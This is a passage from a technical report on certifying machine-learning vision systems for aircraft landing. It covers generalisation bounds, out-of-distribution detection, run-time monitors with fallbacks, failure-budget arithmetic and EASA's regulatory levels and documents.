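Here ε_old and ε_new are the classifier's error rates on the old and new distributions, and d measures how much the two distributions differ in ways that matter to the family of classifiers. A team can estimate d without labels by training a second classifier, from a suitable family, to tell old pictures from new ones. If its best accuracy is a, then ½d is about 2a − 1. An accuracy of 55% adds 10 percentage points to the bound, and 99% adds 98. A network can probably tell real pictures from simulated ones easily, which would make the bound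 useless for a classifier trained on one and used on the other.

The omitted sampling term makes this worse for large networks. With a VC dimension of one million and 110,000 pictures from each distribution, that term alone is about 60. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound this large does not limit it.

The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single classifier in the family can achieve across the two distributions. If λ is large, no classifier in the family does well on both, so training on the old data cannot be expected to produce one that works on the new data. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that measuring λ usually requires some labels from the new domain. A team with enough of those labels could test the network directly on the new pictures and would not need the bound.

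Newer bounds that avoid λ have the same problem. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) describes replacing λ with the error from applying one domain's correct labelling rule in the other, which nobody can measure without labels from both domains.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that neither a small d nor a small λ is enough on its own. They also examined re-weighting, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new data, and constructed two tasks that look the same to the learning program. Re-weighting reduces the error from 100% to almost zero in one task and raises it from zero to almost 100% in the other. Correcting a test score for the proportion of snowy runways is safer, because the team has labelled pictures of snow.

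### Causes that stay the same

The most natural assumption for a landing system is that the processes that produce the images do not change. Perspective, for example, works the same way in Oslo and Madrid. Valentin distinguishes "content", such as the aircraft's sideways offset and heading, from "style", such as the time of day and the airport. A network that recovered the content from geometry alone should keep working when the style changes.

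Training data may not show whether a network has learned the underlying physics. Suppose every runway in the training set is 45 metres wide. One network can calculate distance perfectly from the runway's apparent width. Another might use the runway's angle below the horizon and the aircraft's height. Both methods fit the data, however many images of 45-metre runways it contains. But at an airport with a 30-metre runway, the first network estimates 3 km when the runway is 2 km away, while the second is still right.

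Valentin points out that typical deep learning systems do not represent such hidden variables explicitly, and that even when a model captures them, we cannot always infer which causes which. One remedy is to change a single cause and hold the rest fixed, which simulators do well. LARDv2 renders the same camera positions with several sources, so a team can check whether the network's output depends on the source. This method tests only the causes the team thinks to vary, such as runway width.

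### Whether a detector can learn what is unfamiliar

If nobody can bound the network's error on unfamiliar inputs, a separate detector could try to recognise those inputs so that the aircraft ignores the network's answer. But the detector also has to learn from familiar data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues studied when this can work in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and, more fully, in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call detection learnable if some training method approaches the performance of the best possible detector as the training data grow, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are.

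A detector cannot learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs without some restriction on the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. One reason is that the two can overlap. Light haze, for example, might occur in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, so accepting it misses some unfamiliar inputs and rejecting it causes false alarms. Which choice causes more errors depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, and the training data cannot show that.

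Out-of-distribution detection can remain unlearnable even if the two distributions never overlap. Fang and colleagues proved that, in this setting, detectors based on ordinary fully connected networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but the number of possible greyscale images of LARDv2's size has about 2.5 million digits. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, but are more optimistic about detecting images that clearly differ from the training images in both subject and style.

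Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result and found useful exceptions. Detection can be unlearnable even when the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap and the amount of data needed may vary from case to case without a fixed limit. It becomes learnable if a gap of known size τ separates the two kinds of input. The detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and reject everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data grow. Detection is also learnable when the distributions have smooth probability densities and do not overlap.

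A gap between inputs inside and outside the training distribution is plausible for some faults, such as a camera that suddenly returns random noise. It is much less plausible for weather, because haze thickens into fog gradually. The rule also needs a sensible measure of distance between images, which comparing pixels does not provide.

### Confidence far from the data

Many classifiers report a confidence with each answer. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that this confidence can rise rather than fall when the input is strange.

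A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each, apart from a constant. Moving far enough in one direction eventually leads into a region that never ends. From there, the scores for the different classes keep moving apart at a constant rate. The usual formula for confidence, called softmax, depends on the differences between the scores. For two classes whose scores differ by s, it is

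confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

If s is 0.5 at some point and grows in proportion to distance, the confidence is 62% there, 99.3% ten times as far out, and practically 100% a hundred times as far out. Under a mild condition on the weights, this happens in almost every direction. Rescaling the scores afterwards does not prevent it. In networks built from radial basis functions, which respond only near stored examples, confidence instead falls towards an even split between the classes.

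Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum. They also found a partial remedy in training the network to be unsure about noise images and slightly altered versions of them. This lowered its confidence on noise and unrelated kinds of pictures, with similar accuracy on the original task.

Meinke and Hein later built a classifier whose confidence is provably low far from its training data (*Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, 2019). *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) replaces the fixed weights of the last layer with a Gaussian distribution over weights, which keeps confidence far from the training data below a limit that is less than 100%.

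These methods largely fix the problem that Hein and colleagues identified, but their guarantees concern inputs very far from the training data. An image of a snowy runway may not be far away in that sense, because it has the same range of brightness as any other image and much the same shapes. The guarantees therefore do little to bound the network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs inside the ODD.

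### Measured losses in flight vision

Experiments can at least measure how much performance drops under particular changes. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) used real pictures taken from an aircraft at 27 US airports, a rare kind of data. They trained a runway detector on daytime pictures from 19 of the airports and tested it on 200 daytime and 200 night-time pictures from the other eight. They also generated pictures of 199 airports with the X-Plane simulator. The table gives average precision, a detection score out of 100.

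| Training pictures | Real day pictures | Real night pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real, all by day | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| 10,000 simulated, half of them at night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, with training that aligns real and simulated runways | 67.5 | 43.8 |

The detector trained only on real daytime pictures lost 43 points at night. Much of that loss came from the lack of night pictures in its training data, since simulated training data that included night scenes raised the night score by 28 points. Part of the loss probably reflects the difficulty of night pictures, since the simulator-trained detector also lost 14 points even though its training data included simulated nights.

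The detector trained only on simulated daytime pictures scored 59.0 on real daytime pictures, slightly more than the one trained on real pictures. This is encouraging for simulation, but it does not show that simulated pictures are as good as real ones, because the simulated set had ten times as many pictures and airports, and both detectors had already learned from ordinary photographs.

Performance can also drop when a detector trained on real pictures is tested on synthetic ones, as *Bootstrapping Corner Cases* (2025) reports for an aircraft detector. A poor score on synthetic pictures may therefore reflect flaws in the pictures as well as in the detector.

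*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* also reports many errors on new airports and degraded images. A small detector trained on 22 runways made an error on 20% of pictures of 79 new runways, under a strict test of how well its box fitted the runway. Without a score for familiar runways, it is unclear how much of this was due to the change of airport. When the same pictures were degraded at the highest of three strengths, the share with an error rose to 29% for fog, 41% for frosted blur, 61% for excess brightness, 62% for defocus and 82% for sensor noise. Because the runways stayed the same, these increases are due to the degradation. The fog is an artificial overlay that does not hide distant objects more than near ones, so real fog could be considerably worse.

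*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tested small-drone detectors on several sets of thermal images. On one set, 3% of the reported drones were false alarms when the detector had trained on that set, and up to 76% were when it had trained on another. At the chosen confidence threshold, the detectors missed more than half of the drones even on data from the set they had trained on, so they were far from ready for a safety function.

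The losses also depended on the direction of transfer. Detectors trained on the greyscale sets did very badly on another set, LRDDv3, while detectors trained on LRDDv3 transferred considerably better, particularly to two of the others. In the bound for shifted data, d and λ are the same in both directions, so they cannot explain this difference. A team would have to test with labelled pictures from each set to find the difference.

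## Detecting unfamiliar inputs in flight and falling back

In flight, a run-time monitor must detect when the network's output cannot be trusted, and a fallback then takes over. EASA wants applicants to build systems that can check whether inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution (EXP-05), whether outputs stay within their performance limits (EXP-06), and whether confidence in each output is high enough (EXP-07). If an input leaves the ODD, other functions in the ML constituent should keep delivering the intended behaviour. If conditions leave the operational domain of the whole system, the intended function is no longer possible, and EASA expects alerts and procedures that keep the aircraft safe.

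### Checking measured parameters

An ODD monitor compares measurements with the ranges specified in the ODD. The monitor for the runway detector in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* checks six values, including distance (0.08 to 3 nautical miles) and roll angle (within 10°), and rejects the image if any value is out of range. The study assumes that a satellite navigation receiver would supply the position and inertial sensors would supply the attitude. Engineers can verify such a rule with conventional methods, which is its main advantage over monitors that learn from data.

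The rule can check only conditions that are measured, so a condition listed in the ODD can go unchecked in flight. The ODD in this study also requires clear daylight and a fully visible runway, but the monitor checks neither because the LARD images have no record of the weather.

In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) flew an ODD monitor on a small unmanned aircraft that stood in for an air taxi. A network checked the landing pad for people, represented by puppets, and the aircraft had to abort the landing if anyone was there. The aircraft could operate from the ground up to 100 m and at up to 15 m/s, but the network's ODD covered only 20 to 50 m and up to 10 m/s. The team based these limits on the available training data and engineering judgement. They concluded that the monitoring could support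 both performance and safety. Because the network's ODD ends at 20 m, something else has to keep people safe during the last 20 m of the descent.

### Scoring the picture

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector compares the input with the training data. Torens and colleagues reduced each picture to four numbers measuring its brightness, colour saturation, entropy and amount of edges. They applied fixed limits to remove very dark or blurred pictures, and further limits based on the training pictures. The runway study used the same four numbers, fitted a curve to each number's training values, and rejected any picture with an extreme value.

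These numbers describe the whole picture, so a small but important detail hardly affects them. Worn runway markings may cover only a few dozen pixels out of a million. The detector also checks each number separately, so it accepts an unusual combination of ordinary values.

More sensitive detectors use the network's internal values. A common score is the distance to the k-th nearest training picture:

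s(x) = ‖ z(x) − z₍ₖ₎ ‖

Here z(x) is the list of internal values for the new picture x, and z₍ₖ₎ is the list for the k-th closest training picture. Developers usually set the threshold using familiar pictures that they kept out of training. If 99% of those pictures score below 0.7, developers can reject anything above 0.7 and expect about 1% false alarms on similar pictures. This calculation uses no unfamiliar pictures, so developers can't use it to estimate how many of them will score below 0.7. Feature collapse can cause unfamiliar pictures to score that low.

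Another common score, the energy score, combines the network's scores for all the classes it can recognise:

E(x) = −log Σ exp( f_c(x) )

where f_c(x) is the score for class c. For a detector whose only class is "runway", this is just the runway score with its sign reversed, so it adds nothing to the detector's own confidence.

The runway study classifies both methods as out-of-model-scope monitors, its term for any monitor that reads a network's internal values or outputs, rather than as OOD detection. An odd internal value can come from an odd image or from a network error on an ordinary one, and the score does not distinguish the two. The study therefore judges these monitors by whether they reject the network's errors.

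### Checking the answer

A program can also check a landing network's output against the runway's known dimensions. The four runway corners give eight image coordinates, while the camera's position and orientation have only six unknowns. The program can find the position and orientation that best fit the corners, calculate where the corners should then appear, and measure how far the network's corners are from those points. If one corner is 20 pixels off and the others are right, the four points will usually not fit a runway of the known dimensions.

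With only two spare coordinates, many errors go undetected. If the errors in the eight coordinates are independent and equally large, on average only a quarter of the total squared error appears as disagreement. The rest looks like a different position or orientation. For example, if the network moves all four corners of a distant runway 15 pixels to the right, they still match almost exactly what a camera turned by about one degree would see. Accurate inertial sensors could reveal that error because they measure heading independently.

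A parallel runway of the same size can also pass the geometric check. About 64% of the LARDv2 pictures come from airports with parallel runways, and Valentin and colleagues had to paint a small coloured square on these pictures to mark the runway their network should find.

Other checks compare successive frames and reject a detection if the runway jumps or disappears. They work well against isolated errors but miss an error that persists through the approach.

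### Three monitors in series

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tested three kinds of monitor on the same small runway detector. The ODD monitor first checked the position and attitude, and the OOD monitor then checked the four image numbers. A third monitor ran after the detector and read values from the detector's last layer. The researchers had grouped these values for correct detections in training and recorded the lowest and highest of each value within every group. These ranges defined a box for each group, and the monitor rejected any detection whose values fell outside all the boxes.

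The study uses three measures, each a share of all pictures. Safety gain counts pictures that the detector got wrong and the monitor rejected, residual hazard counts pictures that the detector got wrong and the monitor accepted, and availability cost counts pictures that the detector got right and the monitor rejected. The table gives the results for 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 new runways. The last column, calculated from the others, is the detector's error rate among the accepted pictures.

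| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The study concludes that the monitors complement each other, since together they catch nearly half of the errors, more than any one or two of them. But together they also reject 41% of all pictures. Rejecting the same share at random would have reduced the residual hazard to 12.0%, compared with 10.5% with the monitors. Most of the reduction therefore comes from using the detector less often, and an accepted picture is only slightly more trustworthy than it would be without the monitors.

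The test is harsh partly because it includes many pictures from outside the approach cone, which a well-flown aircraft seldom leaves, so the ODD monitor would probably cause fewer false alarms in service. The test also counts a slightly misplaced box as an error, even when the picture is ordinary. The researchers still consider the loss of availability too high for a safety-critical system.

The OOD monitor did much better on some of the degraded pictures. The table shows a selection.

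| Degradation | Pictures the detector got wrong | Pictures the OOD monitor rejected | Share of the errors it caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise, weakest | 31.9% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Defocus, middle | 42.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Fog, weakest | 24.2% | 40.0% | 37% |
| Fog, strongest | 29.3% | 94.7% | 96% |
| Frosted blur, middle | 38.6% | 19.4% | 16% |
| Frosted blur, strongest | 40.7% | 71.7% | 70% |

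The monitor catches every error under sensor noise because it rejects practically every noisy picture, including the two thirds that the detector got right. This is acceptable if noise is rare. Medium-strength frosted blur is more worrying because the detector's error rate nearly doubles, while the monitor rejects no more pictures than it does in the undegraded set. It also rejects a larger share of the correct answers (22%) than of the wrong ones (16%). Presumably this kind of blur leaves the four image numbers close to their usual values.

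The third monitor helped little with degraded images. Under the strongest noise, it caught only 6% of the errors. One likely reason is that the detector often found no runway, so the monitor had no detection to check.

### Runway features inside the network

Valentin and colleagues define "out of model scope" more narrowly, as describing inputs for which the network's internal values lack the runway features its answer normally depends on. Their monitor checks for those features directly.

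Their network, a vision transformer, divides a picture into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. The individual numbers have no clear meaning, so the researchers searched for recurring patterns across them. They found a dictionary of 512 patterns, which they call atoms. Adding up at most eight atoms approximates the numbers for any patch well.

They then separated content from style by comparing how often each atom was active in pictures from four image sources. Runway edges look much the same in every source, while a colour palette may appear in only one. They classed the half of the atoms whose rates varied least between sources as content and the other half as style. The content atoms they inspected responded to threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines. The network's final step placed 82% of its weight on content.

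That percentage is a poor guide to accuracy. A second network, which was not pretrained on other images, placed 80% of its weight on content but had an average error of 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the first.

The monitor itself is a simple formula:

p = σ( b + Σ βⱼaⱼ )

Here aⱼ is 1 if atom j is active in a summary of the picture and 0 otherwise, and σ converts the sum to a probability that the picture is in scope. The researchers required b to be zero or negative and every weight βⱼ to be zero or positive. The monitor therefore rejects a picture by default, and each active atom can only make acceptance more likely. They fitted the formula with a penalty on large weights, which left about 34 of the 512 atoms in use, and 78% of those were content atoms. A reviewer can look at all 34, which is an advantage over a distance calculated from hundreds of unlabelled numbers.

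The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen in-scope picture higher than a randomly chosen out-of-scope one. A score of 0.5 would be chance and 1 would be perfect. The researchers created the out-of-scope pictures by cropping the same LARDv2 images to areas that contained none of the four runway corners.

The result therefore shows that 34 atoms are enough to tell whether a picture contains the runway, but not that the monitor rejects pictures where the runway's corners are visible and the network may misplace them, such as a runway in snow or glare, or one at an unusual airport. The test included no real photographs, and the pictures used to build the dictionary came from the same test set. Valentin and colleagues point out that an artefact shared by all four sources, such as clear skies, would count as content.

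Researchers could run a more demanding test on the same data by checking whether the monitor gives lower scores to pictures whose average corner error exceeds the two-pixel tolerance. Nearly half of the pictures probably exceed it, since the typical picture has an average error of 1.9 pixels.

An AUROC of 0.96 is also less impressive at the low false-alarm rates that a landing aid needs. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that rejected 1% of good pictures would accept about 44% of the pictures without a runway. Rejecting 5% of good pictures would reduce that to about 20%.

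### Who takes over, and how fast

Engineers often use an arrangement called Simplex, in which a learned controller does the normal work while a monitor checks for problems. If the monitor detects one, a switch hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) includes Simplex in its proposed assurance framework. The standards body ASTM describes a similar design in F3269 for functions that developers cannot fully assure in advance. That design monitors the function's outputs, and Torens and colleagues extended it to also monitor the inputs.

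For collision avoidance, a trusted table can serve as the backup. A landing camera has no such table, so its backup is usually the pilot, a conventional navigation aid or a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the approach and climbs away. A go-around does not require knowing exactly where the runway is, but it only postpones the landing. If frost on the camera caused the alarm, the next approach will probably fail too, and the aircraft must land by other means before it runs out of fuel or battery power.

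An aircraft approaching at 70 m/s on a 3° slope descends at about 3.7 m/s. Suppose the monitor takes one second to confirm that a rejection isn't due to a single bad frame, the crew take three seconds to react, and the aircraft needs two more to stop descending. It can lose up to 22 m in those six seconds. An alarm at 60 m leaves enough height, but one at 20 m may come too late to avoid touching the ground. The approach cone in the runway study extends to within 150 m of the runway, which is about two seconds' flight. Below some height, then, a go-around is no longer a reliable fallback, and the crew or another aid must already have confirmed the aircraft's position.

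Pilots can take over quickly only if they have been following the approach closely. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. EASA's Proposed Issue 03 also extends to operations with a remote human or no human at all, so there may be no pilot on board to take over.

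The backup is also most likely to fail when it is most needed. Dense fog can block the view of both the camera and the pilot. Satellite navigation does not depend on visibility, but in the runway study it also supplies the position for the ODD monitor, so a false satellite position could cause errors in both the monitor and the backup.

Suppose a backup fails once in 1,000 approaches in ordinary weather and once in 10 in dense fog. If half of all alarms occur in dense fog, the chance that the backup fails after an alarm is about 5%, or 50 times the ordinary rate. EASA therefore asks applicants to check that the errors of redundant items are uncorrelated. Butler and Finelli showed that, for rare failures, confirming this lack of correlation takes about as many trials as testing the combination directly.

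### A failure budget

The chance that an unfamiliar input causes harm because the monitor misses it is

P(U) × P(M | U) × P(H | U, M)

Here U means that the approach contains an unfamiliar input, M that the monitor misses it, and H that the network's output is harmful. The vertical bar means "given". If the monitor misses the input, nothing raises an alarm, so the aircraft does not switch to its backup. Harm can still follow an alarm if the backup fails.

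The following numbers are invented to show the calculation. One approach in 1,000 contains an unfamiliar input, the monitor misses 10% of these inputs, and 10% of the outputs on unfamiliar inputs are harmful. The backup fails 1% of the time in unfamiliar conditions and 0.01% in familiar ones. The monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of familiar approaches.

| What goes wrong | Calculation | Chance per approach |
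|---|---|---|
| The monitor misses the input and the output is harmful | 10⁻³ × 0.1 × 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The monitor raises an alarm but the backup fails | 10⁻³ × 0.9 × 0.01 | 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The monitor raises a false alarm and the backup fails | 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Without a monitor, the total would be 10⁻³ × 0.1, or 10⁻⁴, so this monitor reduces the risk by a factor of five. Even a monitor that caught every unfamiliar picture would leave a risk of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, because the backup sometimes fails. These figures exclude the network's errors on familiar pictures, which developers can estimate from the test score.

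False alarms are a much bigger problem in service than the table suggests. In 100,000 approaches, the monitor raises 90 justified alarms and 999 false ones. Only about nine of the 1,089 alarms prevent a harmful output. An airline would have to fly hundreds of unnecessary go-arounds, and its crews would learn that an alarm is nearly always false. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would miss more unfamiliar inputs.

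### Evidence for the miss rate

The 10% miss rate is hard to verify. By the rule of 3/n, catching 30 unfamiliar inputs out of 30 would show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than about 10%, but only if the 30 were a random sample of the unfamiliar inputs that aircraft will meet in service. No list of those inputs exists to sample from, and 30 pictures of the same fog bank are closer to one trial than to 30.

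Developers can only test kinds of input they have thought of, and the result depends heavily on which ones they choose. In the runway study, the OOD monitor missed none of the errors under sensor noise but about 85% of those under medium-strength frosted blur. A team that tested only noise would budget for a miss rate of zero. If the miss rate in the example is 85% instead of 10%, the total risk rises from 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.7 × 10⁻⁵, hardly better than having no monitor. Training on more kinds of unfamiliar input improves the detector for those kinds, but no detector can learn to recognise every kind.

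The factors in the budget may also depend on each other. Suppose the monitor always misses one kind of unfamiliar input, which makes up 10% of the total and leads to harm 55% of the time. It catches all the others, which would lead to harm only 5% of the time. The average miss rate and the average rate of harmful outputs are then both 10%, as in the table. Multiplying these averages gives 1%, but the true chance that an unfamiliar input is both missed and harmful is 0.1 × 0.55, or 5.5%. To avoid this mistake, developers would have to measure harm among the missed inputs, which are the hardest to find.

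### Is lowering the risk enough?

Supporters of monitoring can reply that a monitor need not meet a proven target, because it only has to make the aircraft safer. This is largely right as an argument for fitting a monitor. Even with an 85% miss rate, the monitor in the example prevents more harm than it causes. It would reduce safety only if unnecessary switches to the backup were dangerous enough to outweigh the errors it catches. A designer can estimate the danger of those switches from ordinary flights, without knowing anything about unfamiliar inputs.

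Showing that a monitor helps is not enough when a safety case depends on how much it reduces the risk. If the network alone may cause harm once in 10,000 approaches and the requirement is once in 50,000, the safety case needs evidence that the monitor reduces the rate by a factor of five. A team also needs evidence of the size of the reduction if it accepts a weaker network or a wider ODD because a monitor is there to catch the errors.

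EASA makes some allowance for applicants who cannot fully meet its objectives for learning assurance and explainability. Under objective SRM-01, the applicant assesses whether the remaining risk needs an extra layer of protection, which EASA calls AI safety risk mitigation, and if so provides it under SRM-02. EASA suggests monitoring the output and handing over to a traditional backup, or letting the user switch the function off. It considers this protection more likely to be necessary for more autonomous or critical functions and wants it to be proportionate to the "residual risk/unknown".

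For an unfamiliar input, though, there is no figure for the size of that unknown. EASA also wants applicants to evaluate the mitigation in the safety assessment, and does not let them use it to make up for gaps in that assessment. A monitor with an unmeasured miss rate is therefore a sensible addition to an already acceptable system, but weak grounds for accepting a system that would otherwise be unacceptable.

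### Recording and drift

Service experience can supply some of the missing evidence. EASA wants applicants to decide which data to record (SA-02) and to set metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking whether the design assumptions still hold (SA-03). The monitors' results must also be recorded (EXP-08). The operator can use the records to manage safety, and the developer can use them to look for deteriorating performance. Accident investigators need enough of the inputs and outputs to reconstruct events.

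The records have to include approaches on which the monitor raised no alarm, because that is where its misses occur. If other instruments record the aircraft's path accurately, the developer can compare it with the network's outputs afterwards and find errors that nobody noticed in flight. A three-minute approach at 30 frames per second produces about 5.7 GB of uncompressed greyscale images the size of LARDv2's, so instead of keeping every image, a developer might keep a random sample from every approach and more of the images around an alarm or a large error.

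Drift is a gradual change in the inputs, for example as cameras age or an airline adds new airports. Counting rejections is a simple way to detect it. Suppose the monitor rejected 2% of approaches during development. In 1,000 approaches, the expected number is 20, and chance alone will rarely produce more than 33. If the true rate rises to 3%, the expected number is only 30, and the count will exceed 33 only about a quarter of the time. Over 10,000 approaches, the expected number rises from 200 to 300, and the change is almost impossible to miss. A longer evaluation period is therefore less likely to miss a real change, but it exposes the aircraft to that change for longer.

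Counting rejections cannot reveal drift that the monitor cannot detect, such as a slow build-up of frosted blur on a lens. The later comparison with the flight path can reveal it, but only after the network has made errors in service. A single dangerous approach also will not noticeably change an average over thousands of approaches.

A frozen network does not adapt to drift, so the developer has to narrow the ODD or retrain the network. Retraining means repeating much of the learning assurance process. It also changes the network's internal values, so any monitor that reads them needs new thresholds and new tests.

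## What regulators accept and which systems have been tried

Nobody can yet say how often a trained network will fail on unfamiliar inputs, so regulators limit the uses they will consider. EASA grades each use by how much authority the system takes over from people and how serious a failure could be.

### Levels of AI

In Issue 02 of its concept paper, EASA defines three levels of AI, each with two sublevels. The landing examples below are illustrations.

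| Level | Who decides and acts | Landing example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | The person does both, and the system helps them perceive | The system outlines the runway on a display |
| 1B, cognitive assistance | The person does both, and the system helps them choose | The system recommends a go-around |
| 2A, cooperation | The system can select and carry out actions to help the person reach a goal | The system steers along an approach that the pilot has chosen |
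| 2B, collaboration | The system and the person work towards a shared goal | The system and the pilot agree on a runway and divide up the approach |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | The system does both, and a person can step in from a distance | The system lands a drone while a remote operator is on call |
| 3B, unsupervised automation | The system does both, and nobody supervises it | The system lands a drone with no operator |

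At Level 2 the person oversees everything and can override the system at any time. EASA expects accountability to stay the same at Levels 1 and 2 but to need reconsidering at Level 3. A paper EASA presented in September 2026 also lists a Level 0, for systems that collect and analyse information without interacting with a user or influencing a decision.

EASA assigns each system an assurance level as well as an AI level because the AI level does not measure danger. A Level 1A display that outlines the wrong strip of ground in fog could contribute to a crash, while a Level 3B system that adjusts cabin lighting could be harmless.

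### Limits on criticality

Under Issue 02, EASA will at first accept no constituent that contains items at assurance levels A or B. For unsupervised learning, it will accept only Level D. EASA's reasons are that it has little operational experience with its guidance and that methods for some of the hardest objectives do not exist yet. It considers methods for generalisation bounds even less mature for unsupervised learning.

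Issue 02 also rules out a common way of lowering the assurance level. Under ARP4754, the standard for aircraft systems, two independent Level C items can together support a Level B function, because both would have to fail. EASA does not allow this reduction for items inside an ML constituent, so a team cannot reach Level B by pairing two Level C networks. The restriction is sensible because it is hard to show that two networks fail independently.

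The draft industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, also has a limit of Level C for aircraft. For air traffic management, however, slides from SAE International and EUROCAE give the limit as software assurance level 2, where 1 is the strictest. Issue 02 excludes both 1 and 2, so the standard could cover a level 2 ground system that EASA would not accept.

EASA's first formal rule proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, keeps limits of this kind. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the proposal initially restricts the criticality of AI systems and does not permit them to learn in service. Developers must train offline and introduce each new version through a controlled change process. The ban on learning in service follows because a test score describes one set of weights and no longer applies once the system changes them. EASA did not specify there which assurance levels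 the proposal excludes.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper would allow a system's required assurance level to be lowered by one if the applicant shows that the system makes operations safer overall. An EASA board would judge each case, and the reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failures. The essay does not mention whether trained networks would still be excluded from Levels A and B.

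This "net safety benefit" addresses a valid complaint that conventional certification considers the effects of equipment failure but gives no credit for the safety the equipment adds. Suppose pilots of light aircraft overlook 40 of every 100 nearby aircraft, and a camera system points out 20 of those 40. Although the system misses half of the aircraft the pilots overlook, it halves the number that nobody sees. However, a lower assurance level also means less evidence for the performance figures that support the claimed benefit.

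Issue 03 would also let applicants collect evidence in "shadow operations", in which the system runs on real flights. Its mistakes do no harm if the crew do not rely on its output. A hundred aircraft that each land four times a day would record 146,000 approaches a year. They would need about two years without a failure to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per approach.

### What EASA would ask of Level 3

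Level 3 needs a substitute for the attentive pilot, and *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two. One is remote oversight, in which a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert, and the other is delegated oversight, in which an independent "operational oversight system" imitates a watchful human. Both are meant to satisfy the EU AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight.

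A remote operator or an automatic overseer can step in only if the network's error is detected. A landing network that locks on to a parallel runway may raise no alert, and the remote operator would then have no reason to check it. An automatic overseer is in effect a run-time monitor, and its miss rate is as hard to measure as any other monitor's.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers. It warns against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical settings, which would seem to count against Level 2 as well as Level 3. It also considers a system unsuitable if nobody can understand or track its processing. Applied strictly, that standard would exclude the vision networks that most landing aids need.

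### Which documents have legal force

None of the general documents on trained components is binding yet.

| Document | What it is | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | EASA guidance for Levels 1 and 2 | Published in March 2024; not binding |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed EASA specifications on AI trustworthiness | Published on 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026; EASA's responses were pending in September |
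| Second proposal | Would apply the first one to individual aviation domains | Planned for 2026; still to come in September |
| Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance that adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Published on 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard for supervised learning | Draft; EUROCAE's target date is 31 December 2026 |
| FAA roadmap | Strategy for AI safety assurance | Published in 2024; contains no detailed certification rules |

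*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports the status of the two NPAs, and *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025) gives the 2026 target for the second.

EUROCAE had aimed to have the industry standard ready by the end of 2025, but the date slipped to June 2026 and then to December 2026. The delay is probably due partly to the roughly 1,800 comments that SAE International and EUROCAE had to deal with after the first ballot. EASA wants the standard in time to support its new rules. Without it, applicants would have requirements to meet but no agreed industry method for meeting them.

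The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI across the EU. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that these requirements apply to aviation through the sector's own rules. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 to turn them into specifications, so developers of aircraft systems will probably deal with the Act mainly through EASA.

Until the rules are final, authorities handle each project individually. EASA can issue a special condition, a binding requirement for a novel feature that existing rules do not cover, or it can record an agreed approach in a certification review item. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* is an EASA special condition for small aeroplanes. Its advisory material combines the agency's first concept paper with existing standards for systems, software and hardware.

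### The FAA's project-by-project approach

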